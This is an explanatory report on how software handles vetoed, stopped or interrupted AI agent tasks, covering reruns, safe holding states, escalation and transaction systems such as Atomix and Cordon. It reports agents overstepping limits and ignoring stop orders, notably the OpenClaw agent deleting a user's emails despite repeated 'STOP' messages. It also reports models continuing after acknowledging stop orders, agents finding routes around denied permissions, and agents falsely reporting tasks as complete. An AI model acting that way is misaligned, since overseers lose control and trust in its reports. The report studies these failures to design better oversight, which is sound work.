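Ordinary code can do part of the comparison. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a tool's developer chooses which details of a request determine its key, so rewording the other details doesn't change the key. But if the amount helps determine the key, a rerun that offers supplier B $5,900 instead of $6,000 will pay a second deposit. Leaving the amount out may block a legitimate second payment to the same supplier. A recovery manager could avoid the guesswork by storing the original key and supplying it whenever the rerun reaches the same intended payment.

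Whether a replay is safe depends on the receiving service. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines a checkout interface that requires an idempotency key in its ordinary web version but not in its version for MCP. In the formal model, replaying a checkout without a key could repeat the payment and the order.

### What to carry into a rerun

A rerun agent has only the information in the saved state and whatever someone adds to it. After a veto, it needs the objection and the reason for it, a list of the effects that have not been undone, and currently valid approvals.

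The reason matters because an agent that knows only that something stopped it may simply try again. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, a separate study from ACRFence, tested this with four small open models. Software blocked an action that was no longer safe, and the researchers varied the explanation:

| What the model learned after the block | Share of blocks followed by another unsafe attempt |
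|---|---|
| The record had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of it | 48.2% |
| The record had changed, with its true current state | 26.6% |
| A condition for the action had failed, with the true state | 5.2% |
| Which condition had failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

An agent told that "the manager rejected the one-year contract because the clinic may move in June" is likely to produce a better second plan than an agent told only "step 5 rejected". However, a manager's objection is less precise than a failed database condition, and stronger models may need less help.

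The recovery manager should supply the list of standing effects, because agents don't reliably report their own duplicates. In Li's experiments, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the cases in which they had duplicated something. In a sample travel agent from Restate, the program builds such a list by adding the matching cancellation before it makes each booking, so even a booking whose confirmation never arrives has an entry.

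Restate's example uses the list to cancel everything. For a rerun, each entry also needs a status (standing, reversed or unknown), the original request's key and any deadline. The clinic's list would have an entry for each of the four completed steps. The agent could then plan from the clinic's actual situation instead of the one recorded in the saved state.

A rerun should not simply inherit saved permissions. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software in which an agent restored from a checkpoint has only the permissions that it held at the checkpoint and that are still in force, so a later revocation overrides the saved copy. If an action was sent but no outcome came back, the software treats it as "unknown" and does not resend it on restart.

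A valid approval can take effect more than once. When Khan had several processes resume the same paused approval at the same time, all of them carried out the approved action in 36 of 40 test settings. A shared record that let only the first process claim the approval fixed this. Without such a record, the clinic could place two orders if two members of staff press "resume" after the manager approves a new plan.

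### Checking an old plan against a changed world

By the time an agent reruns a task, some of the facts behind the plan will have changed. Restarting after every change would be safe but wasteful. Zheng and colleagues measured how much harmless work three kinds of check would stop. They took 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting access, and changed the database just before each one took effect. Only some of the changes made the operation unsafe.

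| The check blocks the action if | Harmless changes that led to a block |
|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% |
| The record that the action concerns has changed | 80% |
| A stated condition for the action no longer holds | 0% |

None of the three let an unsafe action through when the stated conditions covered the danger. But the experiment cannot show how often a changed world invalidates a plan, because the researchers chose the mix of harmless and harmful changes. Even the 80% is just the share of harmless changes that touched the record in question. The comparison does show that a change alone is weak evidence against a plan.

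Checking conditions works only if somebody has listed the right ones. The researchers also tested five dangers that their conditions did not mention, and the condition check missed all five. One was an approval that expired after the agent had read it, which the cruder check on the record caught because the expiry changed the record. For a late veto, "the manager still approves" therefore has to be one of the conditions, and the software has to check it at the moment of acting. When a separate service confirmed permission shortly before the action, a revocation timed to fall between the confirmation and the action went unnoticed.

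The clinic's refund claim depends on whether supplier B's offer is still open, whether anyone has already claimed the money and whether the manager still wants it back. A colleague's change to the delivery day should not delay the claim.

### When finishing beats undoing

Forward completion is the better remedy if the veto still allows an acceptable outcome and the clinic can reach it from its present position with less expense, effort and harm to people along the way than going back would involve. The case for finishing is stronger when someone whose help is needed for a compensation refuses, when other people have already built on the change, or when the half-undone state would itself do harm. It is also stronger once the task has passed its pivot.

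Forward completion is the wrong remedy if the manager rejects the aim of the task or suspects supplier B of fraud, because every further step adds to the damage. Finishing also tends to leave the clinic closer to the plan the manager rejected. An agent that works fast enough could make completion the easiest choice every time, so that vetoes would have little effect.

The closest experimental evidence comes from a simpler case. In some of Li's tests, a request to add a batch of records timed out after half had been added, and the right response was to add only the missing half. Four models working without help duplicated records in 25% of these cases. The rate fell to zero when software checked for existing records before a retry, or when the batch had a key. This supports working from a list of standing effects, but the task didn't change in these tests, so they don't show how well an agent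 can amend a plan to meet an objection.

Suppose supplier A has given the clinic's delivery slot to another customer and has no free slot for 30 days. The clinic has gloves for six days and uses 50 boxes a month. Supplier B would sell it one month's supply at $7 a box without the annual contract, and would keep the refund offer open for that month. A third supplier, C, charges $9. The clinic's main options are then:

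| Option | Next delivery | Cost | When it fits the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim the refund and wait for supplier A | Day 30 | $300 fee | If the clinic can borrow gloves for 24 days |
| Buy one month from supplier B | Day 4 | $350 for gloves, plus the $300 fee if the clinic leaves afterwards | If the manager objects to the long contract |
| Buy one month from supplier C and claim the refund | Day 3 | $450 for gloves, plus the $300 fee | If the manager objects to supplier B or to the long contract |

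Undoing as much as possible costs the least but leaves the clinic without gloves for more than three weeks. Either short order is better, even though neither restores the old arrangement. The clinic loses the $300 only if it claims the refund, so the $300 is a cost of leaving supplier B.

The choice between suppliers B and C depends on why the manager said no. If nobody knows, C is the safer guess because it would satisfy either objection and costs only $100 more for the month's gloves. But the manager vetoed one plan without approving another, so the agent needs approval before ordering from C.

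## Stopping safely and escalating to a person

The clinic's software has to choose what state to leave the half-finished switch in while it waits for the manager's approval. Halting at once leaves the clinic without a supplier, even though stopping seems cautious. The clinic would have had a supplier under either the old arrangement or the completed switch.

Even a simple stop carries some risk. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people interrupt running systems, starts with the red button beside an escalator. Anyone may press it, and doing so is generally safe, but the sudden halt can injure riders. Stopping a process plant, such as a refinery, is more dangerous, so operators shut the equipment down in sequence.

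### Stop categories and the minimal risk condition

Engineers have standard terms for these differences. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The last column of this table adds a rough counterpart for software agents, which is not part of the standard:

| Category | What happens to the machine | Counterpart for an agent |
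|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off immediately | Kill the agent's process and revoke its access, whatever it is doing |
| 1 | The controls bring the machine to rest under power, then cut the power | Let the current request finish, record the result, then revoke access |
| 2 | The controls bring the machine to rest and leave the power on | Pause the agent with its access intact |

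An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. For an agent, the choice depends on the step in progress. If the agent is in the middle of a payment, killing it immediately may leave nobody knowing whether the money went out, so category 1 is worth the few seconds it takes to find out. If the agent is deleting files one after another, it would delete more during those seconds, so category 0 is better. Category 2 makes it easy to resume, but it is safe only if the agent stays paused.

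Automated driving adds a test for where to stop. SAE J3016, the field's standard vocabulary, defines a *minimal risk condition* as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the fault and the road, the vehicle may stop in its lane or move out of traffic first. Following an order to stop can still leave a car in danger if it stops in the fast lane of a motorway. Stopping the glove order after step 4 similarly leaves it at risk.

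### A safe holding state for an agent

By analogy, a *safe holding state* is a condition in which an agent's task can wait for a decision without getting worse. It has four requirements:

1. The agent causes no new effects.
2. Staged effects stay frozen, so that nothing releases or discards them.
3. The agent and any helper agents keep only the access needed to establish what happened.
4. Urgent obligations stay alive.

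**No new effects.** *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) turns this requirement into four rules that a program can test. Anything a pause should hold back must wait for the decision. A rejected action must never happen. Each action may happen at most once, even if the task resumes. After the software reports a cancellation or timeout, nothing further may take effect.

None of the six agent frameworks that Khan tested followed these rules. Five of them let a person approve an action beforehand, but all five paused only the branch of work that contained the approval. If the agent had planned another action for the same step, that action went ahead. The manager could be reading "Sign the contract?" while the agent paid the deposit. With live models, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. The fault occurs only when a model plans the two actions in parallel, and it did not appear on more realistic customer-service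 tasks because the models made their changes one at a time.

The agent must not start repairs on its own either. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 incidents that users of programming agents reported publicly. In one, Gemini CLI, Google's programming agent, began making edits nobody had requested, and the user typed "STOP". The agent stopped editing but then ran a command to revert its changes, without checking whether the command would also destroy unsaved work.

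Staged effects, such as an unsent email or unsigned contract, should stay frozen because the manager may want to amend them. However, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which sets out rules for the software around a model, requires a stop to withdraw every open approval request. Otherwise, a colleague could find yesterday's "Send the 40 emails?" and click "yes" after the veto.

Perez points out that reducing an agent's access by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection works whatever the model writes, because ordinary code has to carry out its requests. But if the clinic closes the account that paid the deposit, it may be unable to claim the refund, so the recovery manager needs separate access that the agent cannot use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a range of controls outside the agent's reasoning, from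 slowing the agent down to pausing, isolating or ending it. The stop also has to reach work the agent has passed to others, so *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for reliable tracking of every delegated process.

Some effects of an agent's actions continue after the agent stops. Wang and colleagues describe a telecommunications company's agent that kept sending out field technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the agent did not bring back the technicians already on the road, so someone had to recall them separately.

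This last requirement conflicts with the first, because phoning a technician or asking supplier B for more time is a new effect. One solution is for the overseer to approve in advance a short list of actions that the recovery manager may take during a hold. The list should contain only actions that keep options open, so it could include asking for a longer refund deadline but not ordering gloves from a new supplier.

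### The OpenClaw inbox

A holding state is useful only if the overseer can put the agent into it. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people direct through chat apps. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta (research on making AI systems do what people intend), asked her agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to take no action until she said so. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, this approach had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

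Yue's real inbox was much larger, which triggered *compaction*, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explains that her instruction was lost during compaction. The agent began clearing the inbox, and at 6:00 p.m. she asked it what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She ran to her computer and killed the processes.

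Wang and colleagues report that by then the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, but the deletion was probably reversible. The Daily Star quotes the agent as telling Yue that it had "bulk-trashed and archived" them, and Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days.

Yue's messages probably failed because the program didn't recognise them as stop commands. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change made soon afterwards, shows that the older version recognised a stop only if the whole message was "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. None of her three orders matched, and even "stop!" would not have. OpenClaw then added all three of her phrases to the list in test release 2026.2.24.

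If the software does not recognise a message as a stop request, it treats it as ordinary conversation. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, which describes a later version, such a message by default reaches the model only after the current tool calls have finished. If the agent cannot accept new messages then, the message waits until the whole run ends. A misread stop request can therefore reach the model after the actions it was meant to prevent. OpenClaw's *FAQ* still tells users to ask the agent when they want to end a background process.

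Yue's original restriction and her stop orders were both text in the conversation with the agent. Compaction removed the restriction, and the software did not recognise the orders. Recognising more stop phrases helps, but nobody can list everything an alarmed user might type. A stop control separate from the conversation avoids the problem. Replit's *Message Queue* describes a Pause button that stops the agent's current work and bypasses waiting messages.

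A model may also read a stop order and carry on. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, gave agents a harmless server check and told them to halt partway through. When the order came as a chat message, two older OpenAI models acknowledged it in all 20 trials but never stopped. They typically finished the check before mentioning the order. In a later test with six models, the order appeared in a tool's output, and the agents stopped by themselves in 28 of 120 trials, 20 of them with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When ordinary code watched for the order and ended the run, all 120 trials stopped. This result follows from the design, which is why the design is preferable.

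Yue had the right to stop her own agent but no working way to do it. Perez finds this to be common in an analysis of 1,213 AI incidents coded by two language models. In preventable cases involving agents, the missing element was mostly the technical capacity to stop the agent, whereas for informational and economic harms it was mostly legal or institutional.

Perez also describes the opposite failure, in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A system can guard against both failures by separating the stop from the remedy. If stopping leads only to a holding state, a mistaken stop does little harm, and many people can be allowed to stop the agent. Deleting, refunding and resuming should require proof of identity and authority.

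### When to escalate

Escalation hands the whole choice of remedy to a person, so denying the agent one permission is not enough to stop it from choosing one itself. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies a request. That is useful if the user objected only to one password or file. But if the manager objects to supplier B, an agent that can't sign B's contract might order the same gloves through B's reseller.

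Four situations call for a person:

- *An effect is irreversible.* Someone has to decide which consequences to accept and whom to tell.
- *A compensation has failed.* The remedy relied on it, and further retries may only use up time.
- *Later work conflicts with the remedy.* In the clinic's spreadsheet, both the agent and the colleague changed the delivery day, and no rule can determine which day the clinic needs.
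- *The loss falls on someone else.* The manager can accept a $300 fee for the clinic but can't accept a loss for a stranger.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent that, while exploring a booking system, removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place. The agent's user had no authority to accept that loss for the member, so the decision belonged to whoever ran the list, ideally after speaking to the member. The person who vetoes an action is therefore not always the right person to choose the remedy.

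The other repairs can proceed without a person once the overseer has made clear that the effects should be undone. For example, the recovery manager can restore spreadsheet cells that only the agent changed and report the repair afterwards.

### What the person needs to see

In Yan's incidents, users often stopped the agent and then could not tell which version of events was real. In one case, part of the software reported an error although another part had completed the change. The error invited a retry, which duplicated the work. Interventions fully contained the problem in only 6 of the 30 incidents and partly contained it in 8. Yan chose well-documented failures and coded them alone, so these are not failure rates, but they show why an escalation has to begin with an account of the current state:

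| What to show | Details that matter |
|---|---|
| Completed effects | What changed, what the recovery manager has already reversed, and the evidence for each |
| Pending effects | Staged actions, requests still on their way, scheduled jobs, and what "continue" would run |
| Options | The cost, who pays it and the deadline for each, including the option of doing nothing |
| Uncertainty | Requests with unknown outcomes, people nobody has asked, and guesses about the reason for the veto |

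When an agent escalates to a person, its account should describe the effects of an action rather than the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and files, and in 31 of them the user had approved an uninformative prompt. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

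### Delay and approval by habit

One drawback of escalation is delay. While a question sits in the manager's inbox, a refund offer may expire, and the remedy that was cheapest when the agent asked may no longer be available. Each option therefore needs its own deadline, and the question needs a second recipient in case the manager is away.

The second drawback of asking a person is that it uses up their attention. Claude Code's users approve more than nine in ten permission prompts, perhaps because most requests are sensible. But research on permission prompts, which *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) summarises, shows that people pay less attention to repeated warnings and do not always understand what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. In 80 of the 290 file incidents, the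 user had let the agent approve its own actions, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

Attackers can exploit this fatigue by flooding an approver with requests. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), this always worked on a simulated approver when the number of requests was unlimited. With limits, it still worked in 45% to 60% of trials for most designs.

The usual reply is that only some effects need a person's attention. Shi and DiFranzo would focus that attention on consequential, hard-to-reverse changes, cases of high uncertainty, and actions that affect people other than the user. If an agent asked only about calls that appear irreversible, it would ask one question for every 125 calls at the 0.8% rate in Anthropic's sample.

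This reply is right in principle, but it relies on software to choose which questions to ask. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found in May that screening by risk was the only approach claimed to offer both high security and low fatigue, and that no product used it. Claude Code's automated check of each action comes close. But such checks make mistakes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded what deliberately ambiguous requests had authorised. The simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?* also suggest that reducing the number of prompts helps only if the important ones are kept.

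These measurements cover permission requested before an action. A manager who has just vetoed a plan is already paying attention, so approving out of habit is probably a smaller problem then. The habit could return if every escalation came with a recommended option and a large "approve" button. The prompts in the study of user-authored policies described the action without recommending approval, and an escalation could likewise describe its options without recommending one.

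### If supplier A refuses

Suppose that on a Wednesday morning, supplier A refuses outright to reinstate the clinic's order. The clinic has enough gloves to last through Monday. Supplier B will refund $5,700 of the deposit if the clinic claims it by 5 p.m. on Friday, and will extend that deadline by a month if the clinic buys a month's supply in the meantime.

A compensation has failed, so the recovery manager holds the task and escalates. The contract stays unsigned, and the agent can read the records but can't order or pay. The manager sees that the order with A is gone, that B holds $6,000, that 40 members of staff have read about the switch, and that nothing is on its way. The options are:

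| Option | Cost | Decide by |
|---|---|---|
| Buy one month from supplier B and leave the deposit there | $350, plus the $300 fee if the clinic leaves later | Thursday, for delivery on Monday |
| Buy one month from supplier C and claim the refund | $450, plus the $300 fee | Friday, for delivery on Monday |
| Do nothing | The $5,700 refund, and no gloves from Tuesday | Happens by default |

The message should also state what is still unknown, such as whether any ward has given away its remaining gloves. If the manager gave no reason, the message should say that it is unclear whether the manager objected to supplier B or only to the one-year contract.

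The manager may not answer in time, so the clinic needs a default for the refund. Let q be the probability that the manager wants to leave supplier B. Missing the deadline costs an expected $5,700 × q, because the $300 fee would be lost anyway. Claiming the refund costs an expected $300 × (1 − q), because the fee is wasted if the manager wanted to stay. Claiming is therefore cheaper when q is above 300/6,000, or 5%. If a needless claim would also cost the clinic $1,000 in lost goodwill or worse terms, the threshold rises to 1,300/7,000, or about 19%. The manager has just vetoed the switch to B, so q is probably above both figures, and claiming the refund on Friday afternoon is the better default. The manager can authorise it in one line on Wednesday, before deciding anything else.

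The replacement gloves should have no such default, because an automatic order would commit the clinic to a purchase that nobody has approved. If the manager has not replied by Thursday morning, while both suppliers can still deliver on Monday, the recovery manager should ask a deputy with purchasing authority.

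## Software that gives agents transactions

The clinic's manager faces this choice because each of the agent's calls took effect immediately. Since 2025, researchers have built two kinds of software to handle such effects. Atomix and Cordon hold effects back until a check has passed, so an action can be vetoed before it is committed. SagaLLM and RAC let each call take effect and keep the records needed to compensate for it later.

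### How Atomix delays effects

In Atomix, all of a tool's calls pass through an *adapter*, a short piece of code that states which resources a call touches, which class its effects belong to and how to reverse them. Mohammadi and colleagues needed about 17 lines per adapter. Atomix groups the calls into transactions, and the recommended size is one phase of an agent's work, which is more than a single call but less than a long task. A transaction goes through five stages:

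1. *Record.* Atomix lists every resource that the agent reads or changes. It carries out reversible calls immediately and holds the rest. An agent that sends an email gets back a notice that the message is queued.
2. *Seal.* Once all calls have returned, the program that runs the agents closes the list. Any later addition aborts the transaction.
3. *Wait for earlier work.* Older transactions that touch the same resources have to finish first.
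4. *Commit or abort.* A commit releases the held calls and makes the others final. An abort discards the held calls and compensates for the others.
5. *Report.* After an abort, Atomix marks each effect as *clean* if the compensation succeeded, *leaked* if an irreversible effect got out first, or *unresolved* if a compensation failed, was missing or left a cost behind.

The third stage follows an exact rule. Atomix numbers the transactions in order and keeps a counter, frontier(r), for each resource r. The counter may reach a number e only after every transaction numbered below e that touches r has finished. If transaction T has the number e(T) and uses the resources R(T), it may commit only if

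frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T).

Suppose the purchasing agent's transaction is number 8, and number 7 belongs to a stock-counting agent that uses the same spreadsheet. Number 8 has to wait until number 7 commits or aborts. If number 7 changes a value that number 8 has already read, Atomix aborts number 8 and retries it with the new value. A transaction that uses only the payroll file doesn't wait for either.

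Just before committing a transaction, Atomix can run a check supplied by the operator, which can veto the commit. Atomix doesn't otherwise check whether a transaction makes sense. In one test it committed all 22 invalid transactions, but none after the researchers added such a check.

### The glove order under Atomix

If the clinic's developer classed the cancellation, the emails and the contract as irreversible, Atomix would hold all three. It would pay the deposit immediately, because a refund is possible at a cost. Atomix could also hold the spreadsheet edit, in which case the colleague would never have seen supplier B's price. When the manager vetoed the switch, Atomix would discard the held actions and claim the refund. The clinic would keep its order with supplier A and lose $300, which Atomix would mark as unresolved.

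Approval has its own risk, because Atomix releases held calls one at a time in the order it recorded them. It would cancel the order with supplier A, send the emails and only then sign with supplier B. If supplier B then declined, the clinic would again have no supplier. Mohammadi and colleagues call this a partial commit and point out that no software above the tools can rule it out, because mail servers and suppliers' systems don't offer a way to commit together. Atomix retries the failed call, then stops and records which calls went out. The agent should therefore still sign with supplier B before cancelling with supplier A, consistent with the theory of pivots.

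Holding a call also keeps the agent from seeing the reply. The agent learns that the cancellation is queued, but not whether supplier A accepts it or offers a lower price to keep the clinic's business. Holding calls works best for steps whose results the agent doesn't need, such as announcements.

### What the Atomix tests found

The main test used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The researchers made tool calls fail at random and counted a task as a clean success only if the agent completed it without duplicates or leftover effects. They compared Atomix with seven other methods, including sagas, locks and no protection at all:

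| Method | No faults (10 tasks) | 10% of calls fail (30 tasks) | 30% of calls fail (30 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| The six other methods | 50–60% | 23–40% | 0–7% |

Checkpoint replay restores the agent's saved state and runs the work again. It succeeded 16 times (53%) and Atomix 17 times, a statistical tie. The two were also statistically tied over 114 trials with the lower fault rate (59% and 54%).

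Atomix's lead over the other six methods depends on how faults arrive. When faults came in bursts of three and affected about 12% of calls, Atomix succeeded in 67% of tasks and an agent with no protection in 60%. Real outages probably look more like these bursts than like independent faults. The gap also varied between benchmarks. On web-browsing tasks with a 30% fault rate, Atomix reached 57% and a method that combines locks with a log reached 48%. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote their own versions of the rival methods, and they describe the fault rates as a stress setting rather than an estimate of real-world rates.

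Atomix and checkpoint replay differ mainly in how they handle an email that should never go out, a difference that task success rates don't show. The researchers set up 500 transactions that had to abort, 100 for each of five reasons: a tool failure, a timeout, outdated information, the choice of a different plan, and a veto before the commit.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 | Sent despite a veto, out of 100 |
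|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 | 0 |
| Saga | 400 | 0 |
| No protection | 500 | 100 |

All the methods delivered the 500 valid emails in a parallel test. Two other methods matched Atomix's zero, but only after the researchers wrote 30 to 50 lines of special code for the email tool.

The last column is the one that matters for an overseer, and the methods hardly differ on it. Sagas and checkpoint replay also sent nothing after a veto, presumably because the veto reached them before the email step. So a veto before the commit requires a point where the software requests permission, and several designs provide one. Atomix's advantage is in the other four cases.

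In one smaller test, four agents worked on the same customer order, some cancelling it and others changing the address. They made about five conflicting changes per run without protection, and none in 100 runs with Atomix. In another, the researchers made 30% of compensations fail, and Atomix correctly reported which of 600 transactions had left something behind. With the reporting switched off, 36 transactions were wrongly counted as clean. After a veto, that error would hide the leftover effects from the overseer.

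### How Cordon checks a whole task

Cordon treats the agent's whole task as one transaction, because steps that are harmless individually can cause harm together. *Cordon* gives the example of an agent that investigates a service outage. It reads log files that happen to contain a password-like key, summarises them, and posts the summary to a team chat. Reading logs and updating the team are both normal, but together they may disclose the key. Cordon records which results the agent derived from which others, so it can trace the chat message back to the logs even if the summary rewords them.

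The process has five steps:

1. Cordon intercepts each tool call and attaches it to the current task.
2. It makes local changes in a *shadow copy* of the files. The agent sees its own changes there, while everyone else still sees the originals.
3. It puts outgoing actions in an *outbox*, with the recipient, the content, the sources of that content, the permission it needs and an idempotency key.
4. When the task is ready, Cordon checks the file changes, the outbox and the agent's authority together.
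5. If the check passes, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and releases the approved actions. If it fails, Cordon discards both.

Atomix would have paid the glove deposit immediately, but Cordon would have kept it in the outbox, so a veto before the commit would not have cost the clinic even the $300. But supplier B may refuse to prepare a contract until it has the money, and then the agent can't finish the task in a single transaction.

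The record of sources could also help after a commit. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that if a record is later found to be bad, there is a limited list of effects to compensate for. For example, if supplier B's price quote turned out to be false, the clinic could look up which steps had relied on it and leave the others alone.

After a crash, Cordon leaves the task for a person to review if it can't determine how far a command got. It resends an outgoing action only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't go through.

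### What the Cordon tests found

Cordon's developers built 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect, such as changing a sensitive settings file, sending out a secret or deleting many files. An agent without protection caused the harm in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45, while existing kinds of defence stopped 14 before the commit, detected five only afterwards and missed 26.

In one case, a clean-up command deleted a large number of files inside a folder where the agent was allowed to work. A sandbox only confines the agent to permitted places, so it would not have blocked the command. Cordon's shadow copy showed the deletions as a group before they became final. Their number exceeded the policy's limit, so Cordon discarded the deletions.

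The 14 of 45 combines results for nine kinds of defence, such as prompt filters, sandboxes and output scanners. The developers tested each one against five kinds of risk, so each faced only five cases. They also used simplified versions of these defences instead of the products themselves. A company that ran several of them together might have caught more than 14. All the workflows were harmful, so a program that blocked everything would also have scored 45. To account for this, the developers also ran two sets of ordinary tasks. The agent solved 90% of the customer-service tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and it solved all of the command-line tasks either way.

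The 45 workflows also included a form of veto. In one version an automatic policy approved every risky action, in another it rejected them, and a third mixed the two. Rejection shortened the average task slightly, from 25.6 seconds with no protection to 23.6, and used about a quarter fewer tokens, because it ended the work early. Approval lengthened the average task to 31.4 seconds. These figures don't measure whether the state left after a veto was acceptable to anyone.

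A separate test of rollback used five scripted cases in which an agent made a bad change, the software undid it, and the developers checked whether the work could continue. Cordon passed all 15 trials. Git's ordinary restore command passed none and left a median of 73 differences, mostly because Git ignores files it hasn't been set to track. A more thorough Git clean-up passed 12 and failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions. Cordon's undo took about 4 milliseconds, but the full cycle of failure, undo and check took longer than with Git because Cordon does its bookkeeping in advance.

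### The price of waiting

Neither Atomix nor Cordon helps much when an overseer vetoes an action after the commit. When Atomix commits, it treats the reversible effects as final and no longer compensates for them. Cordon leaves any compensation to somebody else. An overseer who reviews an agent's work the next morning is therefore protected only if the commit is delayed until after the review.

Long waits cause the same problem that led database researchers to sagas. If the purchasing agent's transaction stayed open overnight, Atomix would make other agents wait to use the same spreadsheet, and by morning some of what the purchasing agent had read would be out of date. Shorter transactions avoid this but give the overseer less time. *Agentic Transaction* goes further in that direction, with a check after each cycle of exploring and acting. Frequent checks suit an automatic policy, but a manager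 won't want to approve the same task ten times.

The delay need not make the software slow. Atomix adds about 8 millionths of a second to each step. Private copies can even speed an agent up. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that guesses a coding agent's next tool calls and runs them early in copies of the files. It makes a result visible only after checking that the agent really requested the call and that the files it read haven't changed. On 100 programming tasks, the agent worked 1.31 times as fast, and none of 4,010 audited checks let a wrong result through. The software can't run calls with irreversible effects early. It is designed for speed, but an overseer's veto could use the same private copies.

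### SagaLLM: compensations planned in advance

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga pattern to tasks that several agents share. In its example, a customer wants to travel from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne and back for at most $5,000. People first agree on an itinerary. A language model then turns the itinerary into a workflow of five bookings and creates two agents for each, one to make the booking and one to cancel it.

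Two further agents supervise the work. A validation agent checks each result before the system accepts it, for example whether the hotel nights cover the whole stay and whether the total is still within the budget. It is separate from the booking agents because Chang and Geng don't trust language models to find their own mistakes. If a check fails, a coordinating agent looks up which bookings depend on the failed one, cancels those in reverse order and has the affected part of the trip planned again. To support this, SagaLLM stores outside the agents' conversations the bookings, the inputs and outputs of every step, the reasons for each decision and the links between steps.

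In an earlier version of the paper, Chang and Geng had the software send every revised itinerary back to the user for approval. In the published version, the software replans without asking and returns to a person only if it can't satisfy the requirements. The earlier design works better after a veto, because a traveller who has just rejected a plan will want to see the next one before the software books it, particularly since cancelling a flight can cost a fee.

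Chang and Geng tested the approach in March 2025 on four scheduling problems with Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1. In one, a family plans a Thanksgiving dinner and then learns that the father's plane will land three hours late. Claude 3.7's new plan left the oven unattended and moved dinner past its deadline, although the instructions ruled out both. In another, a traffic accident at 1:00 p.m. slowed all journeys to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan sent a driver to the airport at about 1:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40.

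DeepSeek R1 lost track of a completed step, much as restored agents do when they pay twice. A log kept outside the conversation is a sensible protection against this. But the experiments are weak evidence that SagaLLM's compensations work. Chang and Geng compare individual schedules without reporting success rates, and the agents only planned journeys, so there was no real booking to cancel. They write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic accident correctly, but they also describe o1's schedule as feasible, though not ideal. They leave formal checks of the model-written compensation code to future work.

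### RAC: a log outside the agent

RAC, by Perera and colleagues, doesn't plan for failures in advance. It adds a recovery manager to an existing agent, usually without changes to the agent's code. The recovery manager works as follows:

1. It logs each tool call before the call runs, and then records the result.
2. If a call fails for a temporary reason, it tries again after a pause.
3. If that doesn't help, it asks a language model to find another tool for the same purpose.
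4. If there is none, it compensates for all the agent's completed calls, starting with the latest.
5. It adds a report of what happened to the agent's conversation, and the agent continues from there.

To compensate for a call, RAC needs the name of the tool that reverses it and the information that tool requires. A developer can specify these in the agent's settings, or the tool's maker can add them to its MCP description, for instance by naming "cancel flight" as the counterpart of "book flight". If neither has done so, RAC uses a language model to work them out. A language model chose the compensations in most of Perera and colleagues' tests, although they call the recovery manager deterministic, meaning that it follows fixed rules.

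After a veto, the second and third steps would be wrong. RAC has a second route that goes straight to compensation when a user-written check detects a problem, and a veto could trigger that route. But even if the manager objected only to the one-year contract, RAC would reverse every step for which it has a compensation. Perera and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest partial compensation as future research.

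### How RAC compared with SagaLLM

Perera and colleagues compared four set-ups: a plain agent, the same agent with instructions on how to recover, SagaLLM, and the plain agent with RAC. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran each problem three times. The problems came from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and REALM-Bench, the planning benchmark that Chang and Geng had used.

On the customer-service tasks, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases, while the plain agent succeeded in 45% to 90%. The benchmark also counts a task as a success if the agent declines it and leaves no side effects, so two systems can both score near-perfect with results that are very different for an overseer. In the telecom tasks, where separate figures exist, RAC completed 99% of the tasks and SagaLLM only 2%.

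The systems were about equally successful on the original planning problems, but SagaLLM used far more tokens and time. On a wedding-travel problem, it used about 250,000 tokens and took almost 11 minutes, compared with 10,000 tokens and 15 seconds for RAC.

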